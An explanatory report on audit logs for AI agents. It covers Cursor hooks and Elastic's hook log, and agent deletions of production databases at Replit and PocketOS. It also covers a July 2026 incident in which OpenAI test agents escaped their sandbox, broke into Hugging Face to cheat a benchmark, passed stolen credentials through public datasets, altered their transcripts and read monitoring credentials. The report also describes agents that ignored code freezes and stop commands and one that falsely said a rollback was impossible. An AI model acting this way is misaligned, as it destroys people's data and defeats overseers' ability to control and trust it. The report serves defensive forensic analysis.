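Cursor also offers agents that run in its cloud, but it doesn't run MCP hooks for them, and it runs no hooks at all during their early read-only turns. Elastic's script could run on the other hooks, but it writes to a file on the machine where the agent works, and a cloud machine would normally have no Elastic Agent to collect that file.

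### Compared with Cursor's records and the services' logs

When Elastic published its article, it could use its log to answer questions that it couldn't have answered from Cursor's records. According to the August 2026 version of Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, a company could receive the number of tool calls but no identifier linking them to a conversation. For example, it could learn that a developer's agent had run 60 shell commands, but not what the commands were.

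Cursor has since narrowed the difference. By November 2026 it could also send Enterprise customers the arguments and results of tool calls that agents make on developers' own machines. Customers have to turn this on. Cursor cuts off a call's arguments and results at 8 KiB each (about 8,000 characters) and tries to mask secrets.

| Question | Cursor's audit log | Cursor's export, with content on | Elastic's hook log |
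|---|---|---|---|
| Which command did the agent run? | No | Yes | Yes |
| On which laptop? | No | No field for the machine's name | Yes |
| What did the user ask for? | No | Yes | No |
| What did the tool return? | No | Up to 8 KiB | Not among the searchable fields |
| Who set up a new MCP server? | Yes | No | Only who used it |

The two kinds of record also fail differently. Cursor assembles its export on its own servers after the agent's turn ends, and warns that some turns may lose some or all of their rows. Elastic's script writes a row before a command starts, so the row can survive even if the turn breaks off. But a developer can tamper with a script on a laptop more easily than with a record on Cursor's servers.

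Elastic's approach can also cover several vendors' agents in one format. Anthropic's Claude Code has hooks that can run a customer's program at similar points, and Elastic's full script already labels rows from other agents. Because the rows are in its own database, the company decides how long to keep them and can search them alongside its other security logs.

Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's records, the hook log doesn't show what happens inside the services that an agent calls. Suppose Ben, a developer at the coffee-machine company, asks his agent why a monthly report is wrong, and the agent runs a script called report.py. The hook log would include the command, Ben's name, his laptop and the time. It wouldn't show that the script had read 500 customers' entries in the sales database, because Cursor passes on the command but not what the command then does.

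Niemi fills part of this gap for Claude Code by matching the agent's events, by time and machine, with events from Elastic's security software, which records the processes a command starts, the files it writes and the network connections it opens. For Ben's script, this could show that it connected to the database, but only the database's own log might list the customers. The row in the hook log would look the same if the script had deleted those 500 entries instead of reading them.

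## Deleted databases: when the record comes after the harm

If Ben's script had deleted the customers' entries, even a complete log wouldn't have brought them back. Agents have destroyed live data several times since 2025. Two of the cases, at Replit and PocketOS, are documented well enough to compare what a log could do with what only a check before the deletion could do.

### Replit, July 2025

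Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent 12 days building an app this way. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held live data rather than test data. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

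Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters among his instructions, but the agent kept changing code. The freeze existed only in chat messages, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce one. The agent could also reach the live data, because Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. When some of its queries came back empty, the agent "panicked", in SaaStr's word, and ran destructive commands.

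SaaStr's account doesn't cite any log of those commands. The main record it describes is the conversation, in which the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions". The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. The software writer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got his data back.

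The rollback worked because Replit had saved copies before the deletion. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, the agent automatically takes a snapshot of the whole project at milestones, including the code, files, conversation and any connected databases. Restoring a snapshot discards everything after it. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, this includes the conversation, so a rollback could also remove the agent's own account of the deletion. Copying the chat before the rollback would preserve that account for investigators.

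Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes:

- Separate databases for development and production, with the agent confined to the development one by default.
- A one-click restore.
- A mode in which users can plan with the agent without it changing anything.
- Access for the agent to Replit's own documentation, so that it would know about rollbacks.

NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that none of them enforces a code freeze.

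Replit has since restricted the agent further. *Production databases* says that the agent can't modify the production database at all and reads live data only through a copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. If the agent has dropped a column, publishing drops it from the live database too, after Replit has flagged the risk and the user has approved. The restriction probably doesn't protect an outside database that the app uses with a password the user has stored in Replit.

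### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Nobody published clock times for the Replit deletion, but some are available for a deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and customer-record software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the next 30 hours in an X post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

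The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. Using the token, the agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume by its identifier, and that volume held the live database.

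Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Deleting the volume also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, and the newest remaining backup was three months old. Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive on X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

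Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the command and the token, and adds that Railway recovered the database with all of the customer's data. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane's post went up before the recovery, so it is out of date about what PocketOS lost for good, though not about what happened that Saturday.

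Crane also writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or one environment, but that the page for creating them made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Crane seems to be wrong about environments but mostly right about operations, because apart from a sign-in scheme for outside apps, none of the token types Abdelwahab lists limits what kind of action a token allows. A token for the live site's domains would naturally belong to the production environment, so even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

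When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands unasked. Crane treats the answer as a confession. The answer is fair evidence that the agent had such a rule, though the quoted rule is about commands for Git, a system for tracking versions of code, and doesn't mention storage. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry question.

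### The order of events

A record made after a call has to pass through several steps before it can change anything:

1. The agent sends the call.
2. The effect takes hold.
3. The agent product or the service writes a record.
4. A collector gathers the record into a place where someone can search it.
5. A rule or a person notices the record and raises an alert.
6. Somebody reads the alert and responds.

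A response can prevent the harm only if step 6 comes before step 2. Faster logging shortens steps 3 to 5, but if the record is made after the effect, any response that depends on the record still comes too late. PocketOS's times show how long the gap can be.

| Step | At PocketOS | Time after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Call sent | The agent's command went to Railway | 0 |
| Effect takes hold | Railway deleted the volume | About 9 seconds |
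| Record written | Neither company gives a time | Unknown |
| Record collected | Neither company gives a time | Unknown |
| Alert raised | Neither account mentions an automatic alert | None known |
| Person responds | Crane contacted Railway's chief executive | Within 10 minutes |

Ten minutes is quick for a small company on a Friday afternoon, but it was still about 60 times too slow. Even if Railway had written, collected and flagged the record within one second, and an engineer had been watching the screen, the engineer would have had eight seconds to understand the alert and act on it. The engineer also could not have cancelled the deletion, because Railway's API ran such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them.

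An automatic response triggered by the same record would be faster than an engineer, but it would still come too late to save the database. A program that revoked the token one second after the deletion would protect only PocketOS's other volumes. Saving the database required a check that could refuse the call before it ran.

### One deletion, many deletions, and deletions that can be undone

If an agent does its damage in one irreversible action, a later record can't reduce that damage. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the service. If a PocketOS employee had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard that same day, they would have had 48 hours to change their mind, because Railway delayed deletions made there.

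Some harm outlasts the recovery of the data. PocketOS got its database back, but that didn't undo Saturday's disruption for the rental firms. Sometimes the backups fail too, as they did for a TV show that couldn't air. An agent with access to the production's server wiped the edit of the finished season weeks before release, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

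When an agent takes a long series of actions, someone who sees the early ones in the log can stop it before it reaches the rest. How much this saves depends on the agent's speed and how long it takes someone to stop it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files in that time, or about 470 a second. At a steady pace, a response after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about 4,700 files, and a response after a minute to about 28,000. A response that took as long as Crane's would have saved none. The report relies on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, so the numbers are mainly useful as an illustration.

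If the agent did the cleanup with a single command, a log of tool calls would have only one row for the whole series of deletions, so nobody could use the log to catch the problem partway through. An intrusion with many separate steps, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, gives defenders more chances to notice it before it is finished.

Noticing a series of deletions early helps only if the user can stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an assistant called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after trying it on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and carried on when she told it to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Someone in that position needs a way to stop the agent that works even when it ignores instructions, such as withdrawing its access to the account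 or shutting down the program.

After a reversible action, people can use the record to see what to restore and to which moment, but only if a copy of the data still exists. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent also damaged the developer's Git repository. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of the missing files by name but could no longer recover their contents.

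A log can also list a backup that the user can't open. On 26 February 2026 Claude Code destroyed the systems behind an online course platform, including 2.5 years of students' submissions. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes opening the list of database events at Amazon's cloud service and finding an entry for that night's 2 a.m. backup. Clicking on the entry opened nothing. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

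### What can act before the call

SaaStr's eleven warnings and PocketOS's project rules reached the model before the call, but nothing outside the model enforced them, so they didn't count as checks. As Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The measures below work even if the model ignores its instructions, but each has a drawback.

If the token had been able to change only domains, the PocketOS deletion would have failed with an error. But to keep permissions narrow, somebody has to decide what each task needs, create a separate token for it and replace the token when the task changes, and an agent with too few permissions stops halfway. The service also has to offer tokens with suitable limits. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent could still bypass the server with an old, powerful token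 it found on the disk, so someone also has to remove those tokens.

An approval prompt lets a person refuse a deletion, but people who have to confirm everything stop reading the prompts. The agents at Elastic make so many calls a day that anyone asked to approve each one would probably soon be clicking out of habit. The owner of the course platform had become inattentive in the same way. When the agent announced that it would run a command to destroy what it had created, because that would be "cleaner and simpler", the owner thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead.

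A prompt can also leave out the fact the user needs. At the course platform, the command could be harmless or disastrous depending on the agent's state file, which lists what the tool controls. The agent had swapped in an older file that listed the live systems, and the owner hadn't noticed. At PocketOS, a prompt with the bare command would have shown the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits. An alert reader would have asked why a staging task needed to delete anything, but could not have told from the string whether the volume was live. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, in a step that an agent can't complete by itself. This takes longer, so a service has to keep it for rare and dangerous actions.

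Replit's main remedy was to separate test and production systems, which requires running a second database and moving changes across carefully. Separation fails when an agent working in the test system has credentials that work in production or follows links to live data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there found a token that reached production. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told the agent to work on copies, but the test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", folder-like links that pointed to the live files. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a production environment for a test one in July 2026, with backups that saved only part of the data. Labelling systems "test" and "production" doesn't protect the data unless each system rejects the agent's credentials for the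 other.

**Delayed deletion.** After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and to backups. The delay gives a person time to respond before the deletion becomes final, but it doesn't examine or refuse the call. If this rule had been in force on 24 April, Crane would have had 48 hours to respond instead of nine seconds, and ten minutes would have been more than enough.

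Delaying deletion also has drawbacks. The service has to store data that its customers wanted gone, and someone who deletes personal information for privacy reasons has to wait two days for it to be erased. The delay also covers only certain actions. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days but warns that restoring deleted rows or tables is a separate matter. A rule that delays only the removal of databases would not protect against an agent that emptied every table. A delay is also useless if nobody notices the deletion in time, so a company that relies on one needs a record that somebody reads.

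### Writing the action down first

A system can also record what an agent is about to do. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable piece of software that writes an audit entry before and after each action, and another if the action fails. Elastic's hook log works similarly for shell commands, although Elastic chose to observe its agents rather than block them.

A log entry written before an action, like Elastic's rows, can survive if the action is interrupted. If the company stores the entry outside the system the agent is acting on, it also survives when the action deletes the logs there. PocketOS lost its visible backups because they belonged to the volume that the agent deleted, and it would have lost a log on that volume too.

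Such an entry can prevent harm only if the call waits while something reads the entry and can reject the call. Yu therefore uses separate components to reject calls. One of them checks each call against lists of allowed file paths, commands and internet domains and rejects whatever falls outside them. At PocketOS, a list of allowed paths might have kept the agent away from the file with the token, and a list of allowed domains could have blocked the command to Railway. Yu names reduced capability as a drawback, since the agent may need a domain that nobody listed.

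The entry also has to contain enough detail to judge the action. In Yu's sample code, the entry written before an action records the time, the session and the function name, but not the arguments. In the PocketOS case, such an entry would have shown only that the agent was about to run a shell command, which would not have distinguished the deletion from thousands of harmless calls.

The course platform's owner used Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from a written description and can list its intended changes before making them. The first time, the agent made a list and began to carry it out. The owner saw that it was creating many things that should already have existed, asked why, and cancelled the run. The agent had already created some duplicates, but they did no damage. About an hour after starting work that evening, the agent ran the destroy command with automatic approval,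 which skips the pause for confirmation, and no one read the plan first. The owner now has the agent produce only a plan, reads it, and types the commands by hand.

When a person changes a setup in Railway's dashboard, it collects the changes into a list, shows how they differ from the current setup, and applies none of them until the person presses a button. Replit's publishing step does something similar for database changes and lets the user test them on a copy first. Both are slower than letting the agent act directly, and speed is much of the reason people use agents.

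### The case for logs anyway

Defenders of audit logs can answer that logs deter misuse, help with recovery and show which permissions to remove, so preventing one particular call is the wrong test. The two deletions support these claims to different degrees.

Deterrence works on people who expect to answer for what they do. The agents at Replit and PocketOS each deleted data while working in a conversation that the user could read. SaaStr says that Replit's agent also tried to conceal the deletion, so the visible record does not seem to have restrained it. A log may still deter an employee who is tempted to use an agent carelessly or to blame it for their own actions, but neither case tests that.

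Records other than audit logs helped most with recovery. A snapshot brought the data back at Replit, and off-site copies did at Railway. While PocketOS waited, Crane rebuilt bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. A log of the deletion would have given Railway the volume's identifier and the exact time, but Crane already had the identifier from the agent's command and knew the time to within minutes. A log would be more useful if an agent had altered 300 entries unnoticed over a week, because without it nobody would know which entries to restore.

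The third claim is the strongest, and the Replit case supports it best. The agent had worked on Lemkin's app for more than a week before the deletion. A log that named the database behind each change would have shown on the first day that the agent was testing on live data, and Lemkin could have moved the data or stopped. He had other warnings. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had complained of rogue changes and overwritten code by the end of the eighth day but still seemed positive about the product.

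If the token at PocketOS had only been used to change domains before Friday afternoon, the log up to then would not have shown that the token could also delete storage. Someone could have found the problem in advance by comparing the log with a list of the token's permissions, and then removed the unused ones. Crane writes that Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning of how much this one could do.

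## The Hugging Face intrusion: logs spread over several organisations

PocketOS lost its database to a single command, but a break-in that runs for days leaves thousands of rows, often in the logs of several organisations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises, got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the benchmark. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

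### Who held which log

The agents ran on OpenAI's research systems. They also took over a code sandbox on the internet (a machine set aside for running untrusted programs) and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI's research systems, the sandbox and Hugging Face's platform each had their own records.

| Place | What the records contain | Who held them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | Transcripts of the agents, including their reasoning; messages between agents; network logs; security alerts | OpenAI | Most of what happened inside Hugging Face |
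| Outside code sandbox | Commands the agents ran there | Whoever ran the sandbox | The agents' reasoning, and whose agents they were |
| Hugging Face's platform | Activity on the servers that process datasets, and requests to its API | Hugging Face | Who was behind the requests, and why |

The sandbox was the difficult case because neither company knew its owner. It ran at Modal, a cloud company, under the account of one of Modal's customers. On 30 July, Hugging Face had to correct its earlier statement about who owned it. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had set it up and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another hacking benchmark.

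Hugging Face still retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was stopping the attack, according to the company's own summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. A company under attack normally has only its own service-side record, but Hugging Face also had part of the agent-side record.

### Matching the two logs

Hugging Face published its timeline of the attack on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). To build it, the company took the agents' logs from the sandbox, sorted the entries into shell commands and answers submitted to the test, and matched them with its own platform logs. The agents sent commands from the sandbox and collected much of the output through Hugging Face's API, so one step could leave a command in the sandbox logs and a request in the platform logs.

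The result covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, an average of just under three actions each.

Hugging Face's own logs can't confirm all of these actions equally well. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from one of Hugging Face's production servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The 4,914 actions of 9 and 10 July, 28% of the total, came before that. Hugging Face's servers probably had little or nothing to record for most of them, so the only evidence for those is the sandbox's log.

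The companies' records also give different times for when the agents started using the sandbox. Hugging Face reports that they were running commands there with full administrator rights from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT-services company noze. OpenAI's table of events lists the first commands there at 08:30, about four and a half hours later, and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. OpenAI may have listed only what it could confirm from its side.

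Hugging Face's reconstruction also has trouble identifying who acted. The company writes of "the agent", but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. Commands that 700 agents typed into one sandbox look much like commands from a single agent. For the investigation, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

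The number of agents is also a reason to treat 17,600 actions as a minimum. The average is only about 25 actions per agent, although Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' transcripts as extremely long. Much of that length is probably work on the test itself, but OpenAI also describes agents that reached Hugging Face without going through the sandbox, and the sandbox's log would not include their commands.

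The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face, working from commands, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to take the answers. Their evidence is better on this point, because commands alone don't show a motive.

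### What nobody could recover

Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs and decoded most of the encoded material the agents had sent. It couldn't identify the model, which was possible only with OpenAI's records. In its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards removed or an open-weight one.

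OpenAI's records also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues warn that their datasets are missing a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack.

The answers to some questions about damage depend on which records a reviewer checks. According to noze, Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to change the code), which set off an automated job. The request was later closed and its branch deleted, and nothing from it went live. Both accounts could be true if the review covered only the code as it stood after the branch was deleted.

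Hugging Face also wanted to know whether the agents had copied the whole of an internal database they had read from. Its network logs show how much data moved and where, but not what the data was. According to noze, the logged amounts ruled out a bulk copy.

### Traces that outsiders found

The agents had used public datasets on Hugging Face to leave tools and stolen files for one another, so anyone could see part of the evidence. A threat-intelligence team with no access to either company's systems found two of these repositories through routine monitoring. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the team describes a catalogue of 544 objects, of which it retrieved 510. The catalogue's upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, about 8% of the campaign's duration.

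Hugging Face already knew that the agents had stored things in public datasets. But the files contained details that its summary leaves out:

- A database credential with no expiry date, which would work until somebody changed it.
- Records of an earlier security test by an AI agent, with its private strategy notes and a full transcript, copied from Hugging Face's infrastructure.
- A change to a container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run) whose purpose the team couldn't determine.

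The team reported the credentials to the affected party. Hugging Face may have found some of this itself, since the repositories were on its platform. It had sent copies of the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers can still download them.

These files are the stolen material itself. A log row can show that an agent read a secret, but the file shows which secret it was and whether it still worked. One cloud credential stayed valid for several hours after an agent put it in a public repository, so anyone who found it that evening could have used it. If someone had, Hugging Face could easily have attributed that use to the agents in its reconstruction.

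### Reading 17,600 actions

An investigator reading one action a minute would need about 293 hours to read the 17,600 actions, which is about twelve days without a break or nearly 37 eight-hour working days. The daily counts that noze takes from Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613, the exact total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack.

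| Day | Actions | Hours to read them at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 63 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 19 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 128 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 65 |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 19 |

The agents produced 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, more than five a minute, so one person reading them live would have fallen further behind every hour. Reading even one line per cluster would take more than four days.

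Hugging Face ran language-model agents over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their makers' APIs, but the makers' safety filters blocked the requests. The material was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. This also meant that the working credentials in the log didn't have to leave the company. Hugging Face doesn't argue against the filters, but it advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

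The agents had encoded most of what they sent, so a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found once the model had decoded the data. Even a careful search of a complete log, kept for years, can therefore miss most of the stolen secrets if they are encoded.

It is harder to say how far to trust a model's reading, because Hugging Face's notice gives no error rate. Wijk and colleagues had more material, with over 70,000 messages and files as well as the transcripts, and say they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They estimate they spent about $400,000 on API credits, some of it for experiments.

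Investigators can check the models' reading by sampling it. Reviewing 200 of the 6,280 clusters, picked at random, would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. If the models had misread one cluster in twenty, the sample should contain around ten mistakes, enough to show that something is wrong. But if they had overlooked a single stolen key in a single cluster, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of including that cluster. For rare and serious items, it is probably better to list every credential that the attackers could have reached and replace them all, whatever the models found.

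A log of an agent's actions can also contain text meant to mislead a model. OpenAI found that agents had printed deceptive output to fool the automatic graders of their tests, but saw little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers. A model that reads logs for an investigator could be misled in much the same way as a grader.

### Records the agents could write to

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had altered their own transcripts or faked tool calls, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, but OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log its systems had already stored, while Wijk and colleagues count cases where the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. Such entries are wrong from the start,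 so chaining them with hashes would only preserve the mistake.

A record that an agent can write to is best treated as the agent's own statement and checked against a record the agent couldn't reach. Hugging Face's reconstruction relies partly on logs from the outside sandbox, where the agents had administrator rights and could in principle have edited or deleted entries. Sandbox entries that match requests in Hugging Face's API log are reliable, but most of those for 9 and 10 July have no such match. Nothing suggests that the agents falsified them, though it would be hard to tell if they had.

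Agents may be able to reach even a separate monitoring system. On 19 July, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials.

### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI had early signs. Most of the dates below come from its technical report.

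| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual network scanning. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that its internal package store, where agents fetch software, has been taken over at administrator level. It takes the store offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
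| 9–13 July | The agents carry out the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI writes to Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads OpenAI to its agents' activity inside its own systems. At 17:37 it starts to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found, and the two companies make the connection. |
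| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public. |

OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It added that its investigation had also turned up the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account.

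OpenAI's report dates its first message to 17 July, which is probably right. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's earlier talk at the Black Hat security conference. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the attack of 11 July. OpenAI says it found out on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day, although the headline could suggest that it knew for ten days and kept quiet. OpenAI's account has no outside confirmation, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation.

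Hugging Face was also slow to respond, though it had more than two days between the first leak on 11 July and the last action on 13 July, whereas a deletion leaves only seconds. According to noze, several of its security tools raised signals in that time, but nobody treated the alerts as urgently as they deserved or put them together while the attack was under way. Correlating such signals did eventually expose the break-in, as the company reported in its notice. The attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

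### What would have shortened the gap

Of the details Hugging Face could have shared, the hostname would probably have helped OpenAI most. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July contains no hostnames or account names that another company could search for in its own logs, and there are good reasons to leave these out while an investigation is open. But OpenAI was already writing to Hugging Face privately on 17 July. If Hugging Face had found the hostname by then and mentioned it, OpenAI would have recognised its own server at once, three days earlier than it did.

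Those three days would have made no difference to Hugging Face, since the attack on it was over, but they could have made a large difference to OpenAI. The agents gained control of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. If OpenAI had learned on 17 July what its tests had done, it would presumably have stopped the tests that day.

A notice from OpenAI could have helped even earlier. On 26 May, during separate research, OpenAI's test agents had used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository there. OpenAI's web proxy logged the requests, but in Hugging Face's own log they would have looked like ordinary activity by those users. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. Still, if someone had read the proxy's log and told Hugging Face that the agents were using its users' credentials, Hugging Face would have had someone at OpenAI to ask on 13 July.

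On 6 July, a day after OpenAI found the takeover of its package store, it reported the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand at that time that agents were using the store to pass messages to one another, although there was a record of this and an internal team had seen agents do so in May.

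Labelling every request, for example as "OpenAI test agent", would probably have failed here, though it is the simplest way to identify traffic. The agents weren't supposed to have open internet access, so nobody had reason to label their requests, and agents that got around the network controls would also have bypassed whatever added the label. The hostname and the stolen credentials worked as identifiers only because the agents had left them in both companies' records.

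## One question put to all the logs

Agents doing ordinary office work rarely leave clues like the hostname that linked OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's, so an investigator has to rely on whatever fields the logs share. The table compares six of the logs from the earlier sections.

| Log | One row stands for | How it names the person | Arguments; results | On by default? | Kept for | Identifier shared with another log |
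|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's connector rows (agent side) | A request or a response | ChatGPT user ID and email | Yes; yes, in the response row | No, only on Enterprise with the log platform enabled | 30 days | Conversation ID, in OpenAI's message rows |
| Anthropic's transcripts (agent side) | A message in a session | Claude account ID and email | Yes; yes, up to a size limit | No, the Primary Owner switches them on | Six years by default for sessions on users' machines | Account ID, in Anthropic's OpenTelemetry stream |
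| Microsoft's Copilot rows (agent side, often the service's too) | A prompt and its reply | Microsoft 365 account | No; names of files only | Yes, if the company has auditing on | 180 days by default | Message IDs, for the text in the mailbox |
| BigQuery's own rows (service side) | The start or end of a query, or a table read | The account behind the credential | Query text; number of rows | Yes, always | Depends on the customer's storage settings | None with an agent's log |
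| Slack's audit rows (service side) | A tool call | Slack user | None described | On Enterprise plans | Unclear | App ID, which identifies the agent product |
| Elastic's hook rows (agent side, from a script on the laptop) | One firing of a hook | User name, email and laptop | Command or file path; no | No, Elastic built the log | As long as Elastic chooses | Laptop name, in Elastic's other security logs |

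Nearly every identifier in the last column works only inside one company's systems. Slack's app ID comes closest to an exception, but it identifies the product that made a call, not the task. To match an agent's log with the log of a service it called, an investigator usually has only the person's email address, the arguments and the time.

### Alice's Tuesday, console by console

The manager at the coffee-machine company asked, "Which customer records did agents acting for Alice read last Tuesday, and did any of that data leave the company?" Suppose Alice used three agent products that day.

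- Claude Cowork did the Brandt Hotels task at 10:02. It searched Slack, read the sales database and emailed the repair firm.
- ChatGPT searched Slack for her in the afternoon.
- Copilot answered a question about the complaints spreadsheet, which covers 300 customers.

The sales database is in BigQuery, and the agents of twelve salespeople reach it through one service account. In Slack, Alice's agents use her own sign-in. The case is favourable because the company had every log switched on and the manager asks the following Monday, before any records have expired.

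The investigator has seven places to look. Some are consoles, which are the vendors' web pages for searching their logs. Others are interfaces that only a program can query.

| Where to look | What comes back | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log files | ChatGPT's Slack search and the messages it found | The row doesn't name the tool |
| Anthropic's transcripts | The whole 10:02 task, including the text of the email | The last result is "sent" |
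| Purview's audit log | One row with Alice, Copilot and the spreadsheet's name | No text, and no sign of which customers Copilot read about |
| eDiscovery in Purview | Alice's prompt and Copilot's reply | Only what Copilot wrote, not all that it read |
| BigQuery's log, in two projects | Three queries, each with a customer number | The actor is the service account |
| Slack's audit log | Two searches by AI apps for Alice | No search words and no messages |
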